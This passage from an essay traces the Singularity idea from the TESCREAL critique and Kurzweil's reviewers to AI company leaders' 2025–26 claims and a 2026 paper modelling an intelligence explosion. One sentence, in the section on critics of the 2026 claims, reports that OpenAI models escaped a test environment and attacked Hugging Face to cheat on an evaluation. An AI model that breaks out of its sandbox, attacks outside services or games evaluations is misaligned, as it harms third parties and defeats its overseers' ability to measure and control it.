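The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later gave the criticism a political form. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The name dates from a series on eugenics that Torres curated for an online magazine, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Extropians and cosmists hope that posthuman minds will spread through space. The rationalists here belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Torres has called TESCREAL "a new, secular religion" whose followers build their own heaven.

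In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, follows its division of eugenics into a first wave that tried to control who had children and a second that hoped to use genetic engineering and related technologies. The biologist Julian Huxley is a clear link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

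The history is real, but it does not show what Kurzweil's readers believe now. Many eugenicists wanted the state to stop some people from having children, while Kurzweil wants to give new abilities to people who are already alive. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. A better argument would criticize the values that have survived, without relying on Huxley. Kurzweil measures minds in calculations per second and generally treats more intelligence as better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people of very different abilities have equal worth.

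In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that these movements share assumptions, such as the belief that AI will be among the most important technologies. But they can share assumptions without sharing a program. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who might look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. To the charge that the movements are a secular religion, Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

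Gebru and Torres partly anticipated this objection. According to Globaia's digest of their paper, not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. This makes the claim fairer but harder to test, because an AI researcher who rejects every item on the list is no longer a counterexample.

James Hughes, the sociologist in Garreau's "Transcend" chapter, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the TESCREAL grouping from the political left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they compare it to a conspiracy theory about a Silicon Valley elite, and say the left needs its own hopeful view of technology. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because the seven movements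 do overlap. Bostrom, for example, helped found organizations or develop ideas in several of them.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the critics' ideas have religious roots too. It traces their attacks on millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's origins could discredit it, those debates would count against Gebru and Torres as much as Huxley counts against the transhumanists.

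Gebru and Torres end by proposing that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety tests for a system when they know what it is supposed to do. This proposal does not depend on the ancestry of Singularity ideas. Testers can compare an X-ray program's readings with known diagnoses, but no list of tests covers a system that might do anything. Companies already sell general-purpose models, so the proposal would now mean restricting existing products as well as changing research plans.

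## How have the press, researchers and AI companies treated the idea since 2005?

When *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, reviewers could treat the Singularity as one inventor's vision. Over the next two decades, many researchers who took the idea seriously stopped using the word. By 2026, the heads of several AI companies were announcing that the Singularity had begun.

### The first reviews

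Newspaper critics mostly enjoyed Kurzweil's book without quite believing it. Janet Maslin of the New York Times called it "startling in scope and bravado" but found much of the thinking "pie in the sky" and noted that Kurzweil dwelt more on good outcomes than on risks. The novelist Anthony Doerr, in the Boston Globe, found it surprisingly elaborate and persuasive. In Nature, the physicist Paul Davies called it great fun but said readers should take it with "a huge dose of salt". He also raised the familiar objection that exponential growth never lasts. John Quiggin's review was more demanding because he compared the forecast with the rest of the economy.

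The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also argued with the book in detail in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains in a century, but he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts did, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. He also doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. If a mind ran 10,000 times faster than ours, we could still follow its history in extreme slow motion. This is a good reply to Vinge in principle, but a person would need 27 years to retrace one day of that mind's thinking.

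### The engineers' verdict

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineering society, published a special issue on the Singularity, with articles by Vinge, Robin Hanson and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The editors thought the debate was "too rarely a real argument" because people were fixated on avoiding death, according to the announcement in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008). They expected technology to change people's lives but not to extend them indefinitely, according to the issue's introduction.

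The magazine also asked well-known scientists and engineers for their opinions. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely, and noted that the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood had never arrived. He added that processing power was not "a pixie dust" that solved every problem. Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors had given the idea much of its plausibility, was also skeptical.

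Pinker was right that imagination is not evidence. But Kurzweil had also offered measurements, and he agreed that fast hardware would not be enough, so Pinker didn't address his actual argument. Pinker's "not the slightest reason" also looks too strong now, since greater processing power has done much of what he doubted it could.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) wrote in *Singular Simplicity* that the story's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity", which is why it appealed to people who would normally have questioned it. A reader wondering whether minds can live in computers may forget to ask whether the price of computing will keep falling.

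Some skeptics were as confident as the believers. In *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), the physicist Stephen Hsu said he was sure the Singularity would not happen in his lifetime, and he did not expect a machine to pass even a strong version of the Turing test. He argued that evolution had packed a huge amount of information into our brains and genes, and that AI would somehow have to replicate that process. Language models later avoided much of this work by learning from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. Hsu's prediction about the Turing test now looks much less likely to be right.

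### From a summit to a magazine cover

In the Guardian article *Will machines outsmart man?*, Grossman (2008) compared the people at that October's Singularity Summit in San Jose to startup founders hoping for a "hockey stick", a sales graph that suddenly turns upward. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University the same year, at a NASA research center in California. It taught entrepreneurs and executives to look for exponential trends.

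Time put the idea on its cover in February 2011, with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The writer, Lev Grossman, admitted that super-intelligent immortal cyborgs were hard to believe in, but he called the Singularity a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth. Kurzweil, however, expected people to overcome aging well before 2045, the year in the headline.

Tim Urban, who writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why, brought the argument to a younger audience in two long essays in January 2015. He asks readers to imagine bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as much, the man would have to bring a person to 1750 from much more than 250 years earlier, perhaps from before farming. Urban uses this to illustrate acceleration, then puts dates on Kurzweil's sequence of 14 and 7 years, with a twentieth century's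 worth of progress between 2000 and 2014 and as much again by 2021.

By 2021 readers could check that claim against their own memories. The previous seven years had brought much better machine learning and the first mRNA vaccines, compared with airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, computers and the moon landings in the twentieth century.

Urban's second essay draws heavily on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the year before. Bostrom's book is an awkward match for Urban's first essay, which depends on a kind of argument that Bostrom had deliberately avoided.

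### Researchers keep the question and drop the word

In 2008 and 2009 the main American society for AI research, the AAAI, had a panel study the long-term future of the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the society's president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. It thought the public and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer ones. Its members still wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems.

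David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took the opposite approach and kept the word in his title. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he rebuilt Good's argument from three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
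3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step holds only if no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle prevents it.

This is a great improvement on "unquestionably", because a critic can say exactly which premise is wrong. David Thorstad, for example, later criticised the growth assumption behind the third. The argument is also much weaker than the popular versions. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so a superintelligence that first arrived in 2200 would fit his conclusion but would be too late for both Kurzweil's dates and Vinge's. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only 51 percent.

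By then the word "singularity" had become a burden. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, sold its name and its summit to Singularity University, and the next year it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dispensed with the word because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and because it had gathered an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopianism. He wanted to discuss only the intelligence explosion and the machine superintelligence that might result.

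Bostrom changed the argument as well as the label. He opens with Hanson's growth eras but says he places little weight on them, and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on fitting curves. A mistake in one of Kurzweil's charts would therefore not affect Bostrom's argument, but the argument also has the drawback of not supplying a date.

Bostrom knew the term's connotations firsthand. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had encountered these ideas two decades earlier as a transhumanist, in a movement that expected accelerating technology to lead to the Singularity. Although he avoided the word, Pacific Standard ran a skeptical article about his book under the headline *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*.

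Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was similarly careful in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (a title Becker later used for his chapter against Kurzweil). He said he wanted to avoid grandiosity and "sci-fi" baggage, and he preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". He mentioned "the Singularity" as a name for the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and rejected that view because factories and biological experiments take time. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", a phrase close to Pinker's, but he still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

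Researchers kept studying the idea under its older name, the "intelligence explosion". In 2025, for example, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months.

### Company leaders bring the word back

*The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT, and the press treated Kurzweil more respectfully than it had in 2005. Much of the coverage consisted of interviews and profiles rather than tests of his argument. The Guardian took its headline from his forecast that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The New York Times pointed out that he was 76 and that his margin of error was shrinking.

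A year later, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) used the word in a new way, to describe a gradual change. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, while noting that people still died of disease and most did not talk to AI all day. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected each new wonder to become routine, so that the singularity would happen "bit by bit".

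He made the claim more strongly in July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been writing much the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in the foothills of the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Amodei still preferred another term, "the AI exponential". His co-founder Jack Clark was more willing to use the word, and published a short story in *Import AI 458* about what a good singularity might be like (Clark, 2026).

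These statements share a word with Vinge and Kurzweil but not much else:

| | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) | Altman (2025–26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What has to exist | Minds greater than human | Machine intelligence a billion times greater than all human intelligence | AI that helps people build better AI |
| When | 2005 to 2030 | 2045 | Now |
| Can people foresee what follows? | No | In outline, yes | In outline, yes |
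| How it feels | The old rules stop working | A rupture, for people who have not enhanced themselves | "Impressive but manageable" |

Altman's condition is by far the easiest to meet. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, so the strength of this feedback loop is what matters. Altman also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kevin Kelly had made the same observation to criticize Kurzweil's chart, and it counts equally against Altman's claim that people have passed an event horizon.

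He also considers the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a month, a 120-fold speed-up. It is hard to see how the change could still be gradual at that speed.

Altman made some predictions that readers can check. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and he thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. By August 2026, OpenAI was claiming that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If those results hold up, the first prediction came true.

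Critics of the 2026 claims often used their own definitions of the singularity. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Fortune that this did not prove a singularity, because the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both sides. An article from the University of Sydney adds that a model never edits its own weights while it is running, and that people start every round of improvement.

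These are sound reasons not to call the systems independent, but Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine with its own goals. A machine that always followed instructions could still design a better successor, and then another, faster each time.

As newspapers often do, Quiroz-Gutierrez also gives Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 without saying whether Kurzweil's earlier predictions came true on time. He describes Kurzweil's Singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, which is much closer to Vinge's version than to Kurzweil's gradual merger of humans and machines.

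### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on the intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Clark; and Horvitz, who had chaired the skeptical panel of 2009. Those from companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

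In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They cite Good and Turing, but not Vinge or Kurzweil. They concentrate on software because a better model can start work almost at once, while a better chip may need a new factory.

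The first part of their mechanism is a larger workforce. They estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least two million expert researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. The AI workforce would then write software that let the same computers run more or better AI researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on a number they call r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table's first row is their calculation from average estimates across three areas of AI research, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The other rows apply their formula to lower values.

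| r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace of progress afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 1 | As long as the last | 3.4 years | The same as today's |
| 0.8 | 115% as long as the last | 6.3 years | About a quarter of today's |

The evidence does not clearly favor the first row. The estimates of r for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 0.8. Chan and colleagues add that past software gains may have depended on growing computing power, in which case r would be lower if computing power stayed fixed. The estimates also leave out factors that would raise r, such as improvements made after a model's initial training.

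The first row also shows hyperbolic growth. If r stayed at 1.39, progress would become infinite after about 19 months. The authors reject that result because hardware speed is limited and some problems can only be solved one after another. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually.

Time is the hardest limit to avoid. By the ninth doubling in the first row, software quality would be doubling every two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers would have to train models much faster or keep improving them without starting again, and the authors say it is unclear how far either can go. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Some slower patterns of growth still outpace any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

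Computing power may also be a limit, because researchers need it to test ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. There is little direct evidence about tasks that resist automation. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

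They ask governments to require companies to report how much research they have automated, prepare ways to limit its pace, and write emergency plans. These measures would be useful even if r is below 1, because the reports would help show that.

The press coverage was more dramatic than the paper. The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun linked an intelligence explosion with human extinction in its headline, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망* (최, 2026). The paper mentions extinction as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. The story also says that researchers from Meta took part, though none of the paper's 22 authors gives Meta as an affiliation. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not an author.

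### New evidence or new interests?

In 2009 no AI system could write a useful program from a plain description, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. Researchers who went from skepticism to concern may simply have been responding to this progress. Horvitz is the clearest case, because he led the earlier panel. He works for a company that sells AI, but he did in 2009 too. Hinton and Bengio hold university posts and have less to gain from exaggerating what AI can do.

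Many researchers had changed their minds about the idea before the results of 2026. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. It reports that many in the field expect AI to transform the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because they think AI will automate AI research.

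The new evidence is mixed. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous problems within about three years. This comparison overstates the case for a fast takeoff, because checking a proof takes far less computing than testing a new way to train a large model.

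Interests better explain the tone AI companies take. Their leaders have reasons to say both that the technology is enormously important and that customers needn't fear it. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, noticed that Altman's essay did both, hyping AGI while playing down its arrival. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* makes a similar point about the essay's title, which suggests that the effects will be large but manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman offers reassurance when the default outcome is "not fine".

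Axios also reported that a startup called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches", and summarizes his essay as claiming that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because Altman mentions whole classes of jobs disappearing and says the industry still has to solve the safety problems.

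Self-interest is a weaker explanation when people ask for limits on their own work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Such a warning can still make the product seem impressive, and rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But someone who only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to request mandatory reports and a power to halt research.

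Amodei avoids the word despite having much the same financial interest as Altman, so money alone does not explain who uses it. Temperament probably matters too. In December 2017, years before ChatGPT, Altman wrote on his blog that the merger of people and machines had "already started". His evidence, much weaker than what he had in 2026, was that phones told people what to do and social media determined how they felt.
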